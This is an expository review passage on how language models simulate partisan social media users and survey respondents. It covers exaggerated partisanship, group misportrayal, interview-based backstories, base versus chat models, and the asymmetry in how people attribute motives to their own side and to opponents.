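
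The paper also reports that the models caricatured both left-leaning and right-leaning users, but right-leaning ones more. Yet when given past posts, all six models wrote at least twice as many pro-Democratic replies as the real users, and somewhat fewer pro-Republican ones. These findings are compatible, because a model can exaggerate each Republican it simulates while also writing pro-Democratic replies for many neutral users. Anyone who simulated this whole conversation would still get far too many Democratic voices, which may matter more than the greater caricature of right-leaning users.

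### Toxicity, emojis and hashtags

To measure hostility, Nudo and colleagues used Perspective API, a classifier that scores how likely a comment is to drive someone out of a discussion. They counted replies scoring above 0.6 out of 1 as toxic. About 5% of the real replies were toxic. Models given only a political leaning produced very few toxic replies. Models given past posts produced more, and Google's two models exceeded the human rate. Gemini was therefore among the least faithful of the large models on tone, although it was the most faithful on political sides.

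They also ranked each simulated reply by toxicity among the 30 posts in its prompt. If the replies came from the same distribution as the posts, they would rank in the middle on average, and about 1 in 31 (3%) would be more toxic than all 30 posts. Most models' replies ranked above the middle, and those from Google's models clustered at the very top.

This ranking is weaker evidence than the 5% comparison. Most posts probably have low toxicity scores, so a tiny difference in score can move a reply up many places. People may also be ruder when they answer a stranger's political post than in their other posts. Ranking the users' real replies in the same way would have shown how much of the excess also appears in real replies.

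Emojis and hashtags give the clearest evidence of overused traits. The next table covers replies that the classifier labelled pro-Democratic.

| Source of the replies | With an emoji | With a hashtag |
|---|---|---|
| Real users | 13% | 4% |
| DeepSeek, leaning only | 39% | 83% |
| DeepSeek, past posts | 66% | 71% |

Nudo and colleagues write that the excess is greatest when the model is given past posts. That holds for emojis, whose use rose in 15 of the 18 combinations of model and label, but hashtag use fell in 15 of the 18. The real posts apparently led the models to use fewer hashtags, though still far more than real users do.

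The figures for individual emojis and hashtags are less reliable. The rainbow emoji appeared almost 20 times as often in DeepSeek's replies as in real ones, and hashtags such as #MAGA up to 10 or 15 times as often. But the real users' partisan replies contain only 76 hashtags, so the human rate for any one hashtag may be based on only a few cases.

Nudo and colleagues measured how quickly new words become rare as more replies are collected. The models' replies looked varied in small samples but became more repetitive than people's in larger ones. Giving the models past posts brought their vocabulary closer to the human pattern.

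### The classifier, the users and the posts in the prompt

The stance classifier labels a message neutral unless it explicitly supports one side, but real replies often express support only in context. "Exactly right" under a pro-Trump post is partisan, even though it names nobody. A model that restates its whole position in every reply will therefore look more partisan than a person who holds the same view and leaves it implied. Some of the measured rise in partisanship could come from simulated users stating their opinions more explicitly, which would not mean that those opinions are more extreme. It would still be a caricature, since real people don't announce their allegiance in every reply. Human judges who could see the whole conversation would help to distinguish more explicit opinions from more extreme ones.

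An example in the supplement shows a failure that the consistency score can't detect. A post attacked people who refuse to vote for Biden, and the real user replied with a warning against voting for him. Google's small model, imitating this user, began "Exactly!" and then said that "they" were letting the radical left destroy everything. Its reply is strongly pro-Republican, so it would score well for a Republican user, but it agrees with a post from the other side.

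People who post about an election at least 50 times aren't typical voters, or even typical users of X. This doesn't explain the exaggeration, because Nudo and colleagues compared each simulated user with the real person it was based on, but the result may not hold for other people. Models might exaggerate less when simulating people whose posts contain less partisan material, or they might exaggerate more if they fill the gaps with stereotypes.

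*Next Reply Prediction X Dataset* (2026), by contrast, collects millions of replies to political posts on X in English and German and removes the most active repliers (the top 1% in English and 5% in German), which leaves at most 24 examples per person. Its prompt presents three of a user's earlier replies as the model's own, each with the post it answered. Running the stance and toxicity measures on such a sample would show whether generative exaggeration extends to people who post less.

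The choice of past posts is probably a bigger problem. They all come from a dataset about the election, so a user who wrote mostly about gardening and sometimes about Trump would appear in the prompt as someone who writes only about politics. The prompt also describes the posts as showing the user's "topics of interest". Nudo and colleagues acknowledge that users' general posts might have given different results.

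### Prompt or training

Nudo and colleagues argue that the exaggeration comes from how developers train the models, not from the design of the prompt. Their experiment can't establish this because they never compared two versions of a model that differed only in training. They changed the prompt and kept each model the same, and DeepSeek's on-side replies for Republicans doubled.

The two prompts also differ in more than the amount of context. For the user with a leaning of 0.3, the first prompt gives that number and includes a note that values near 0 are neutral and values close to 1 are right-leaning. Mixed replies are consistent with that instruction, but the scoring counts this user as a full Republican. Some of the jump from 45% to 95% may therefore come from an artificially low starting point. Both prompts limit replies to 100 characters, which leaves room for little more than a slogan,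 although more than a quarter of the real replies were longer.

Their explanation of how training causes the problem is doubtful too. They suggest that models learn to give extra weight to slogans and labels because these help to predict the surrounding words. But training to predict text also penalises a model for expecting slogans too often. If a share $q$ of replies contain a hashtag and the model expects one with probability $p$, its average penalty is

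$$-q\ln p-(1-q)\ln(1-p).$$

With $q$ at 4%, a model that assigns hashtags a 4% probability has a penalty of 0.17, while one that assigns them 71%, DeepSeek's rate in the table, has a penalty of 1.20. This first stage of training should therefore discourage the excess, at least on text that resembles the real replies. More likely causes are chat training, which rewards answers for other qualities, and a prompt that makes the reply look like a demonstration of someone's politics.

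Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, provide some evidence that chat training matters. They had nine open models imitate users of X, Bluesky and Reddit, and trained a classifier to distinguish their replies from real ones. Base models were harder to detect than chat models. However, the classifier measured how human the text looked overall, so a base model could pass while still exaggerating a user's politics.

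Pagan and colleagues found that a model can get better at sounding like people on a platform while getting worse at matching what a particular person would say. A written description of the user didn't make the replies more human-like. Adding ten of the user's own replies did, cutting the classifier's accuracy by about 2 to 6 percentage points, and adding relevant earlier posts cut it by another 2 to 10. But in the setups where the classifier was least accurate, the replies were also less similar in meaning to what the user had really said. On Reddit, the typical similarity fell from 0.25 to 0.20. This is consistent with the results of Nudo and colleagues, who found that past posts improved the models' vocabulary and distorted their politics.

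The study by Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues has since appeared in *Online Social Networks and Media* as *Generative exaggeration in LLM social agents* (2026). Its abstract still attributes the distortion to the models' "internal optimization dynamics". As of October 2026, nobody appears to have repeated the experiment. The closest study, *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos, 2026), simulated social networks, keeping the model fixed and removing parts of the persona.

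The personas were based on respondents to the 2020 ANES. The full version gives the person's party, their vote, and the groups and politicians they "love" or "hate" (those they rated at least 90 or at most 10 on the feeling thermometer). With GPT-4o-mini, the gap between simulated feelings toward the two parties was 15 points too large. Removing the love and hate lists reduced the gap to its real level. Removing the party label and then the vote pushed it below that level, although the personas still stated the person's ideology.

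The researchers made the same changes in a simulated version of Twitter, where 500 users read, reposted and followed each other. With full personas, almost nobody followed a user from the other party. With all three kinds of statement removed, the share of ties that crossed party lines came close to the 21.5% that an earlier study had found among US legislators on Twitter. Michailidis and colleagues admit that legislators are an odd standard for ordinary users, and no version of the personas matched all of the study's real-world benchmarks. Removing the statements only from the short public bios that other users saw had little effect, so the polarisation came mostly from the statements in each simulated user's own prompt.

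Unsurprisingly, models exaggerate party differences less when they are given less information about party. But GPT-4o-mini still made the gap too wide when given lists of loves and hates that accurately reported extreme ratings. Michailidis and colleagues suggest that a model treats every line of a persona as an instruction to act on, even though a survey records only where people stand and not how much they care. A model could treat thirty posts about an election the same way.

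Unrelated details in a persona don't seem to reduce the exaggeration. Adding "You love soccer" to half of the personas and "You hate soccer" to the other half did not change political polarisation. This is a weak test, though, because it added only one sentence to each persona and left all the political statements in place. Replacing most of a user's election posts with posts about other subjects would be a stronger test. If the exaggeration persisted, the prompt would be a less convincing explanation for it. Running the same prompts on a base model and its chat version would then show how much chat training adds.

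## What simulated partisans think of the other party

A simulated Republican might answer the way Democrats imagine Republicans would. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, argue that language models are prone to this mistake whenever a prompt gives them a group label. They trace it to the training text. Online writing rarely states the author's race, age or disability, so a model has little chance to associate Asian Americans' writing with Asian Americans. The phrase "the Asian person" appears mostly in text about such a person, which an outsider may well have written. A prompt containing the label would then lead the model to answer as outsiders describe the group.

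### Members, imitators and models

To test this, Wang and colleagues recruited 3,200 Americans across 16 identities based on race, gender, age and disability. Some participants answered as members of a group, and others imitated a group they didn't belong to. Four chat models (GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two small open ones) answered as the same identities, 100 times per question. Some questions asked what it is like to belong to the group, some asked for political opinions, and some asked for a judgement, such as whether a message was toxic.

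The researchers compared the answers using six measures, from shared vocabulary to the difference in average ratings, and checked whether each of four models was significantly closer to the imitators than to the real members. The question about what life is like gave 24 comparisons per identity. The models were closer to the imitators in 23 of these for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. The two questions on political opinions gave 48 comparisons per identity. The models were closer to the imitators in 32 of these for non-binary people, 27 each for people with impaired vision and Generation Z, and 26 for women, but only 15 for White people. The judgement tasks showed no such effect, because the labels made little difference to anyone's answers.

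When asked to respond as a person with impaired vision to a question about immigration, GPT-4 said that it couldn't fully see the images of crowds at the border. A sighted person imagining blindness might well write that, but someone who has lived with it for decades probably has views on immigration that have nothing to do with eyesight.

Some of the measures could be misleading. If real members' answers vary more than the imitators' do, a model's answer will on average be further from the members' answers than from the imitators', even when it is exactly in the middle of both groups. Comparing average ratings avoids this problem, so agreement across several measures is stronger evidence than a high score on one. But the 24 comparisons aren't independent, because all six measures score the same answers.

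Party wasn't one of the 16 identities, and the results for it may differ. Wang and colleagues think the problem is worst for groups that outsiders mention more often than members do. White Americans, for example, seldom remark on their own race. Partisans often state their party, many times in the same sentence as their opinion. But people who strongly dislike Republicans also write a great deal about them.

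If the problem arises because text isn't linked to its authors' identities, a prompt that resembles what a member of the group would write should help. Wang and colleagues found some support for this when they replaced labels such as "Black man" with names such as Darnell Pierre, which often moved the answers closer to those of real Black men and women. Names helped less with simulations of White men and women. Because a name suggests race and gender but is a weak clue to party, anyone simulating partisans needs another way to get the model to draw on what partisans themselves write.

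### Surveys in which partisans misjudge each other

Kang, Moon and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas*, took the problem to party politics. They point out that ordinary polls are poor at detecting it. Democrats know roughly what Republicans think about taxes, so a model that answers as a Democrat's idea of a Republican will still look accurate. The test needs questions on which members and outsiders disagree. Kang and colleagues call a simulation "deep" if it gives the members' answers to such questions and "shallow" if it gives the outsiders'. They took their questions from three surveys:

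- In summer 2022, the Pew Research Center asked Americans, including 1,886 Democrats and 1,551 Republicans, how each party's members compare with other Americans. There were five traits (morality, honesty, intelligence, hard work and open-mindedness), each with five answers running from, say, "a lot more moral" to "a lot more immoral".
- In summer 2021, Braley and colleagues asked 813 Democrats and 723 Republicans whether they would support six ways of subverting democracy for their party's benefit, and whether most members of the other party would. The list included ignoring court rulings, closing polling stations in the other party's towns and using violence to block laws.
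- In November 2018, Moore-Berg and colleagues asked 533 Democrats and 520 Republicans how warmly they felt toward each party, and how warmly they thought the other side felt toward each.

Each of the three surveys measures a gap. The hostility gap is the difference between how a party's members rate themselves and how the other party rates them. The subversion gap is how willing one side believes the other is to subvert democracy, minus how willing the other side says it is. The third, which Kang and colleagues call the meta-perception gap, is the difference between how the other side feels and how people think it feels. All three gaps are large among human respondents. Partisans overestimate both how willing their opponents are to subvert democracy and how extreme their opponents' feelings are.

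The hostility gap isn't strictly a misperception, because no survey can establish whether Democrats really are lazier than other people. The other two gaps can be checked against what the people in question say about themselves. But the subversion questions are worded as "would you" for one side and "would most Democrats" or "would most Republicans" for the other. People tend to think better of themselves than of the average person, and few will admit to wanting violence, so part of the subversion gap could appear even if nobody distrusted the other party. Asking Democrats about most Democrats as well would show how large that part is.

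### Backstories from interviews with a base model

To get deeper simulations, Kang and colleagues replaced the party label with a life story. They had base models generate a participant's answers in an interview, using ten open questions from an American oral-history project. The questions begin with "tell me the story of your life" and go on to friends, neighbourhood, political views, race, health and vaccines. The model generates each answer with the whole interview so far in its context. They hope a long first-person account will resemble what real members of a group write about themselves, and so lead the model to continue as one of them.

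Base models can produce incoherent or off-script text, so a chat model checks every answer. It rejects contradictions, stray computer code, remarks by a third person and passages where the participant starts asking the questions, and the base model then generates a new answer. This process produced about 40,000 interviews, averaging 2,500 tokens. *Anthology*, an earlier method by some of the same researchers, used only the prompt "Tell me about yourself" and produced much shorter stories.

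One simulated Democrat is a songwriter in Montclair, New Jersey, who supports same-sex marriage, wants lower taxes and smaller government, and despises extremists on both sides. A simulated Republican has many gay and lesbian friends online and is very excited about vaccines. Simulated partisans usually lack such mixed opinions. However, the checking isn't perfect. The songwriter says he was born in India and later refers to "white men like myself", which is possible but looks more like an inconsistency in the model's output.

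When a backstory doesn't mention a party, the researchers include it in a prompt, ask the model about the person's party 40 times, and use the frequency of each answer as its probability. They then match each real respondent to a backstory with similar demographics and politics.

### How close the simulated hostility comes

Kang and colleagues compared their backstories with the *Anthology* stories and three ways of listing a person's party and demographics. They also tested a method in which simulated experts, such as a psychologist and a political scientist, write notes on the backstory. GPT-4o, a chat model, then reasons from those notes to the person's most likely answer.

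The table gives the results for the Pew questions. The rows between the real respondents and GPT-4o are averages over five base models. "Distance" measures how far the simulated answers would have to move along the scale to match the real ones, apparently as a share of the scale's length. The party in the gap columns is the one being rated, while the party in the distance columns is that of the people answering.

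| Source of the answers | Hostility gap, Democrats | Hostility gap, Republicans | Cohen's d, Democrats | Cohen's d, Republicans | Distance, Democrats | Distance, Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real respondents | 1.63 | 1.61 | 2.21 | 2.26 | – | – |
| List of questions and answers | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Profile beginning "I am" | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
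| Profile beginning "You are" | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| *Anthology* stories | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Interview backstories | 0.89 | 1.06 | 1.03 | 1.34 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o with experts' notes | 1.26 | 1.49 | 3.63 | 3.76 | 0.16 | 0.15 |

No method produced as much hostility as real partisans express. With a plain list of facts, Mistral-Small, one of the base models, produced a gap of only 0.05 for Democrats, so its simulated Democrats and Republicans thought almost equally well of Democrats. The interviews came much closer but still produced only 54% of the real gap for Democrats and 66% for Republicans.

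In their abstract, Kang and colleagues report an improvement of up to 87% in the match with human answers. In their main results, the largest reduction in distance within one model is 81%. It occurs with Qwen2.5 for simulated Democrats on the warmth questions, where the distance is 0.163 with the plain list and 0.031 with the interviews. The gain over the *Anthology* stories is much smaller. On the Pew questions, the interviews reduce the average distance by about a quarter for Democrats and slightly increase it for Republicans.

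They also tried interviews with one, two, five and ten questions, and report that longer backstories work better. The question about political views is sixth on their list. If the shorter interviews used the questions in order, only the ten-question interview asked about politics, so the improvement from five questions to ten may have little to do with length. Checking for consistency made a clearer difference, cutting the distance on the warmth questions by 41% for simulated Democrats and 54% for simulated Republicans.

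### Small differences that look enormous

GPT-4o came closest to the real hostility gaps, yet its values of Cohen's d are about 65% too high. Cohen's d expresses a difference between two groups in units of the spread within them:

$$d=\frac{\text{difference between the averages}}{\text{pooled standard deviation}}.$$

Dividing the gap by d therefore gives the standard deviation. For ratings of Democrats, real respondents have a gap of 1.630 and a d of 2.208, so their standard deviation is about 0.74. GPT-4o has a gap of 1.262 and a d of 3.632, so its standard deviation is only about 0.35. If GPT-4o's answers had varied as much as real ones, the same gap would have given a d of 1.7, which is below the real value instead of above it.

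Kang and colleagues found that GPT-4o rarely chose the end points of the scale, such as "a lot more immoral". Its simulated partisans are each milder than many real ones, but they agree with each other so closely that the two parties' answers barely overlap. The instruction to predict the person's most likely answer probably contributes to this.

The effect is stronger on the subversion questions. GPT-4o's gaps were 0.46 and 0.50, compared with 0.45 and 0.40 for humans, but its d values were 3.6 and 4.6, compared with 1.9 and 2.0. A researcher who used these d values to plan a study would recruit far too few people, as with the feeling thermometers that Bisbee and colleagues examined.

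On the Pew questions, Kang and colleagues' interview personas understate the differences between the parties rather than caricature them. The gap is always too small, while the implied spread within each party ranges from about 15% below the human figure to nearly 40% above it. Uncertainty about party could both shrink the gap and widen the spread. If a fifth of the supposed Democrats answered like Republicans, and a fifth of the supposed Republicans answered like Democrats, the gap would fall to 60% of its true size and opinion within each group would become more varied. Unstable answers could also widen the spread, since Bang and colleagues found that life stories made Qwen's simulated people less reliable.

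### Whether the simpler prompts gave outsiders' answers

Kang and colleagues treat the failure of the simpler prompts as evidence of shallow simulation, but the hostility results don't fit that explanation very well. Democrats overestimate how much Republicans dislike them, so a model that answered as a Democrat's idea of a Republican should produce too much hostility. These models produced far too little. The plain lists more likely failed because base models made little use of them.

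The answers to the subversion questions fit the diagnosis of caricature better. If simulated Republicans admit to everything Democrats suspect them of, the gap between what Democrats suspect and what Republicans admit disappears. With the plain list, the average gap was about half its human size for both parties. With the interviews, it rose to 78% of its human size for the Democratic figure and 65% for the Republican one. But vague answers to every question would also make the gap too small.

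Results for the warmth questions vary widely between models. For the Republican figure, real people have a gap of 1.18. With the plain list, two Qwen models gave gaps of about 4.5, nearly four times as large, while Llama 3.1 gave −0.77, which would mean that people underestimate how extreme the other side's feelings are. (A difference between two answers on a five-point scale can't exceed 4, so this measure presumably combines several questions.) With the interviews, four of the five models came within 0.2 of the human figure, but the fifth was still more than twice as high. For the Democratic figure, all five had a lower d than real people.

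The interviews also improved answers to Pew surveys on food and on artificial intelligence, where party stereotypes matter much less. With Qwen2.5, the distance on the AI survey fell from 0.057 with the *Anthology* stories to 0.019 with the interviews. This suggests that the interviews make the simulations more realistic in general, but it doesn't confirm the explanation from training text. If the interviews worked by replacing the outsider's view with the member's, they should help most where the two differ.

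In their surveys, Braley and colleagues asked Republicans what they would support and asked Democrats what most Republicans would support. Kang and colleagues could have used this data for a more direct test, measuring whether a simulated Republican's answers are closer to Republicans' own answers or to Democrats' guesses, as Wang and colleagues did for their 16 identities. Kang and colleagues report only the distance to real party members' answers.

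### When a simulation should be wrong about the other side

A campaign group might test a message on simulated Democrats before telling real ones that few Republicans would support violence. The simulated Democrats must start out overestimating that support. Otherwise they have no misperception to correct, and the message will seem to have no effect. For this purpose, the simulation should reproduce the full misperception, and reproducing only half of it is a partial failure.

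A journalist might ask the same simulated Democrats how many Republicans would support violence, and report the answer as a fact about Republicans. The answer is good evidence only of what Democrats believe, and a more accurate simulation would make the report more wrong because it would reproduce Democrats' misperceptions more closely. The same problem arises for anyone who wants a model to explain a political opponent's position fairly.

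A useful simulation of both parties must have Democrats who misjudge Republicans as real Democrats do, and Republicans who describe themselves as real Republicans do. The gap between the two groups' answers can't show on its own whether both are accurate. If real Democrats rate Republicans' willingness to subvert democracy at 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, and real Republicans rate their own at 0.2, the gap is 0.4. A simulation with ratings of 0.8 and 0.4 has the same gap, but its Republicans rate their own willingness twice as high as real Republicans do. Comparing each group's answers separately with those of real partisans would expose the error.

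### Sharing money with the other side

In *Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans*, Moon, Kang and colleagues (2026) had simulated partisans play two games in which favouring one's own party can cost money, unlike expressing dislike in a survey. In the dictator game, a player divides $10 with a stranger, knowing only the stranger's party. In the trust game, whatever the player sends is tripled, and the stranger decides how much to return. Partisan bias is the amount sent to a member of one's own party minus the amount sent to a member of the other party.

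The researchers used interview backstories with three base models and added two things to the prompt. The first is a question about what year it is, answered with the year of the original human study. The second, which they call consistency filtering, repeats who the simulated person is and which party is involved, and removes implausible replies.

The next table compares this method with a plain list of party and demographics, which received the same additions. The errors are averages over the three models and both parties. Each player had 10 dollars or, in the 2015 trust game, 10 raffle tickets.

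| Human study | Real partisan bias | Average error, plain list | Average error, backstories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator game, 2014 | 0.67 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Dictator game, 2019 | 2.40 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Trust game, 2015 | 0.93 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Trust game, 2019 | 1.94 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

This is a better result than the surveys gave, but the backstories account for only part of it. Moon and colleagues tested the additions separately only on Mistral-Small. With that model, the backstories alone produced about half of the human bias in three of the games and almost none in the 2015 trust game. Adding the year and the consistency filtering brought the bias to between 90% and 108% of the human level in all four. A long life story seems to affect how the simulated person treats opponents only when it is combined with a reminder of party. The combination also worked on two other models, so it is less likely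 that the researchers simply found settings that suited one of them.

Partisan bias in the dictator game was more than three times as large in 2019 as in 2014. Whitt and colleagues, who ran the 2019 study, suggested that Americans had become more partisan. But the instructions had also changed. In 2014, the party was a line of information about the other player, whereas the 2019 instructions ended with a question about how much the player wanted to send to "REPUBLICAN" or "DEMOCRAT", in capitals.

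Moon and colleagues simulated every combination of year, wording and participant pool. Changing the wording added 1.18 dollars to the bias, changing the year added 0.40, and changing the pool made almost no difference. In the trust game, the wording again had the largest effect (0.41), followed by the pool (0.27) and the year (0.16).

If people react as the models do, much of the apparent rise in partisanship came from the instructions. This hypothesis is useful, but it assumes that wording affects base models about as much as it affects people, and earlier tests found that small changes to a prompt can shift a model's answers considerably. Researchers could test the hypothesis at modest cost by giving one set of instructions to half of a new human sample and the other set to the rest.

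### What chat training changes

Moon and colleagues argue that researchers should use base models to simulate people. In their view, chat training replaces a base model's many voices with a single helpful one and removes unpleasant traits. They call the result the Lake Wobegon effect, after the fictional town where all the children are above average. Contempt for the other party would presumably be one of the traits removed.

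Their evidence is a comparison of how well base and chat versions of the same models predict posts on Reddit. The measure, perplexity, is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right),$$

where $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the $i$th token that actually followed. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Chat training typically raised perplexity by 50% to 100%. So chat models have lost some ability to predict ordinary people's writing, but nothing follows directly about how they would divide ten dollars. Moon and colleagues never had a chat model play the games.

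Other results suggest that chat models don't always make partisans too nice. The partisans that Bisbee and colleagues simulated with ChatGPT were slightly more hostile than real ones, and GPT-4o came closer to the real hostility gap than any base model did. But the chat models' answers were clearly less varied than real people's. Wang and colleagues also found this for their 16 identities. In 100 answers to one question, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to cover only three of the five possible positions. Raising GPT-4's temperature, which makes its answers more random, produced gibberish before the answers became as varied as people's.

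Wang and colleagues attribute this flattening to training that rewards the more likely text, so they expect it in any model trained on internet text in the usual way. Lyman, Hepner and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Large Language Model Alignment and Algorithmic Fidelity in Social Science Research*, instead trace much of the loss of variety to the second stage of training, which they call alignment. They describe base models as well calibrated, meaning their probabilities match the frequencies in the training text.

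Moon and colleagues prefer base models. Lyman and colleagues, several of whom belong to the group that introduced silicon samples, compared base and aligned versions of six open models with each other and with people, and concluded that neither kind is better for every purpose. Alignment makes a model more likely to take on an assigned role, which they call steerability, but the simulated people become less varied. It also makes the model refuse some requests and lecture about others. A base model keeps more of the range of human opinion, including its prejudices, but is harder to direct.

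Kang and colleagues' results look much like this trade-off. Their base models hardly reacted to a party label and needed thousands of words of life story to become moderately partisan. GPT-4o became strongly partisan, with too little variety. The comparison can't isolate the effect of chat training, because GPT-4o is a different model and was given experts' notes and told to reason step by step, a procedure Kang and colleagues didn't use with any base model.

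Refusals are a particular problem for questions about the other party because these questions are meant to be offensive. Kang and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1, a chat model, refused to answer whether its simulated partisan would support closing polling stations in Democratic areas, saying that this would be voter suppression. Another chat model answered but ignored the backstory and chose "never" because the policy was unfair. A model that does this will understate how much partisans on both sides would support these policies. Its simulated partisans might still suspect the other side of supporting such policies, since answering a question about most Republicans doesn't require the model to endorse anything. The subversion gap would then be too wide, even if the suspicion was realistic.

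## How a value learner could inherit biased judgements of opponents' motives

A partisan who suspects the other party of wanting to subvert democracy has a theory about why its members act as they do. A value learner also needs theories about people's motives, because it has to infer what they want. Suppose someone asks a value learner to draft a compromise on immigration. If it infers that the party demanding stricter border controls wants to protect its supporters' wages, it can look for another way to protect those wages, but it can propose far fewer compromises if it infers that the party simply hates immigrants.

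### How people explain a conflict

*Motive attribution asymmetry for love vs. hate drives intractable conflict* (Waytz, Young and Ginges, 2014) reported five studies of how people explain their own side's part in a conflict and their opponents'. In the first, 285 American Democrats and Republicans were randomly assigned to rate what motivates either their own party or the opposing one when the two clash. Three items concerned love (empathy, compassion and kindness toward the party's own people) and three hate (dislike, indifference and hatred toward the other party's people).

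In two further studies, 497 Israelis and 1,266 Palestinians judged why many Israelis supported bombing Gaza and why many Palestinians supported firing rockets into Israel. They said how much each group's support came from love of its own side and how much came from hatred of the other.

| Who answered | Scale | Own side, love | Own side, hate | Other side, love | Other side, hate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
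| US partisans | 1–7 | 4.47 | 3.63 | 3.53 | 4.56 |
| Israelis | 1–4 | 3.10 | 2.30 | 2.23 | 3.27 |
| Palestinians | 1–4 | 3.34 | 3.29 | 2.77 | 3.45 |

All three groups saw more love than hate in their own side's motives and more hate than love in the other side's. The effect is large by the usual standards of psychology. Its partial eta squared (roughly, the share of variance it explains once other effects are set aside) was 0.23 for the Americans, 0.50 for the Israelis and 0.24 for the Palestinians. Palestinians rated hatred almost as highly as love among their own side's motives. When they had to pick one, 58% picked love as their own side's motive and 83% picked hatred as the Israelis' motive. The corresponding figures for Israelis were 72% and 90%.

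In a second sample of 498 Israelis, those who saw more hatred and less love in Palestinians were less willing to negotiate (a correlation of −0.23) and less likely to say they would vote for a peace deal (−0.15). Both correlations are weak. Among Americans, the correlation with willingness to negotiate was only −0.05, which could easily be chance, although those who saw more hatred in the other party were less optimistic about resolving disputes (−0.30). "Drives" in the paper's title is too strong for these results, which also don't show which way the influence runs. Someone who already opposes negotiation may find it convenient to believe that the other side is full of hatred.

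Asking the Israelis to imagine how a typical Palestinian thinks, or how that person feels when a loved one dies, did not change their attributions. A financial incentive worked better in the last study, in which 331 American partisans rated both parties. Waytz and colleagues offered some of them the chance of a $12 bonus for judging the opposing party's motives most accurately. Participants without this offer rated their opponents' motives 5.27 for hate and 3.89 for love. Participants with the offer reversed this usual pattern, rating hate 4.35 and love 4.70.

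However, Waytz and colleagues defined accuracy as matching what members of the opposing party said about themselves, so participants may have predicted their opponents' answers instead of reporting their own beliefs. Participants also became slightly more optimistic about reaching agreement (3.52 against 3.14 on a seven-point scale), so some of the change may have been genuine. Either way, many partisans apparently know that their opponents would claim to act out of care for their own people, even if they don't normally believe it. A model that has learned from partisans' writing could also have this knowledge without using it.

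Hughes and Stewart (2025), in *The influence of perceived threat on the motive attribution asymmetry bias*, describe their two studies as the first replication. They asked 635 American partisans nearly the same questions in December 2018, and another 641 in 2019, and found effects about as large as the original (0.26 both times). The effect persisted when 500 of the second group answered again three months later. People who felt more threatened by the other party judged its motives more harshly but judged their own party's motives no differently. Hughes and Stewart did not preregister their analysis, and like the original American studies, theirs relied on online volunteers.

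### Who is mistaken

If each side says that it acts mainly from love and the other mainly from hatred, someone must be wrong. The asymmetry alone doesn't show who, since people may misjudge their opponents, flatter themselves, or both. Waytz and colleagues therefore use "bias" to mean a tendency to answer in a certain way, not an error.

Their American samples are also lopsided, with Republicans making up only about a fifth of participants. Across the two American studies, Republicans rated their own party almost the same for love (4.10) as for hate (4.04). The data clearly show Republicans' harsh view of Democrats, but the flattering view of one's own party comes mostly from Democrats. Hughes and Stewart recruited far more Republicans (441) and report that both parties' supporters judged the other side more harshly when they felt threatened.

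Other research gives some reason to think that partisans overestimate their opponents' hatred. Penn Today, the University of Pennsylvania's news site, describes work by a team led by Amber Hye-Yon Lee and Yphtach Lelkes that challenges the popular assumption that dislike of the other party unites American partisans more than attachment to their own does.

Dolan (2022) reports in *Democrats and Republicans see each other as "more stupid than evil"* that partisans disparage each other's intelligence more than their morality. Someone who thinks the other party is stupid can explain a harmful policy without assuming hatred or any intent to harm.

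### Why behaviour doesn't settle the motive

What a person does depends on what they want and on what they believe. Consider a legislator who votes to cut a food programme. Let $w$ be how much she cares about the recipients, with a negative number if she wishes them ill, and let $b$ be the effect she thinks the cut will have on them. As far as the recipients affect her decision, her reason to vote for the cut is

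$$w\times b.$$

Suppose one legislator votes for the cut because she cares about the recipients ($w=1$) and believes that it will help them into work ($b=1$). Another votes for it because she wants to hurt them ($w=-1$) and believes that it will leave them hungry ($b=-1$). The product of value and belief is 1 in both cases, so the two legislators have equally strong reasons for the same vote, and we can't tell their motives apart by observing more votes of this kind. A third legislator might care about the recipients and know that the cut would hurt them, but vote for it because she misread the bill.

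Evidence about beliefs can separate the first two. If both legislators learn that similar cuts left people hungry, only the one who cares has a reason to change her vote. Their own accounts of their motives are less useful, because a hostile legislator has good reason to claim that she cares.

Group conflict has the same problem. *Negative and positive externalities in intergroup conflict* points out that taking part often both helps one's own group and harms the other, so the motive could be love of one's own group, hatred of the other, or both. Psychologists separate these motives with games in which a player can pay to help their own group without affecting the other, or pay to help it in a way that also harms the other. In *"Ingroup love" and "outgroup hate" in intergroup conflict between natural groups*, Weisel and Böhm (2015) used such games with football fans and supporters of political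 parties. They found that hatred can be an important motive, so an observer who attributes it to an opponent is sometimes right. Its importance depends on how hostile the groups are, whether morality divides them, and whether expressing it means doing harm or only withholding help.

Bayes' rule makes the problem precise. It is easiest to use with odds, here the probability that a motive is hostile divided by the probability that it isn't:

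$$\text{new odds}=\text{old odds}\times\frac{P(\text{act}\mid\text{hostile})}{P(\text{act}\mid\text{not hostile})}.$$

Suppose an observer starts by giving a hostile motive a probability of 0.2 for their own side and 0.6 for the other. The odds are 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25 and 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. If an act is equally likely whether or not the motive is hostile, the fraction in the formula is 1 and the odds do not change. After a thousand such acts, the observer still assigns probabilities of 0.2 and 0.6, though they may well feel that experience has confirmed them.

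Now suppose each act is half as likely from a hostile person as from one who isn't, as offering a concession might be. If the acts are independent, three of them multiply the odds of hostility by ½ × ½ × ½ = 1/8. The odds for the other side fall to 1.5 / 8 = 0.1875, a probability of 0.1875 / 1.1875, or about 0.16. For the observer's own side, the probability falls from 0.2 to about 0.03. The odds are still six times as high for the other side, because the evidence was the same for both, but the difference in probability has shrunk from 0.40 to 0.13.

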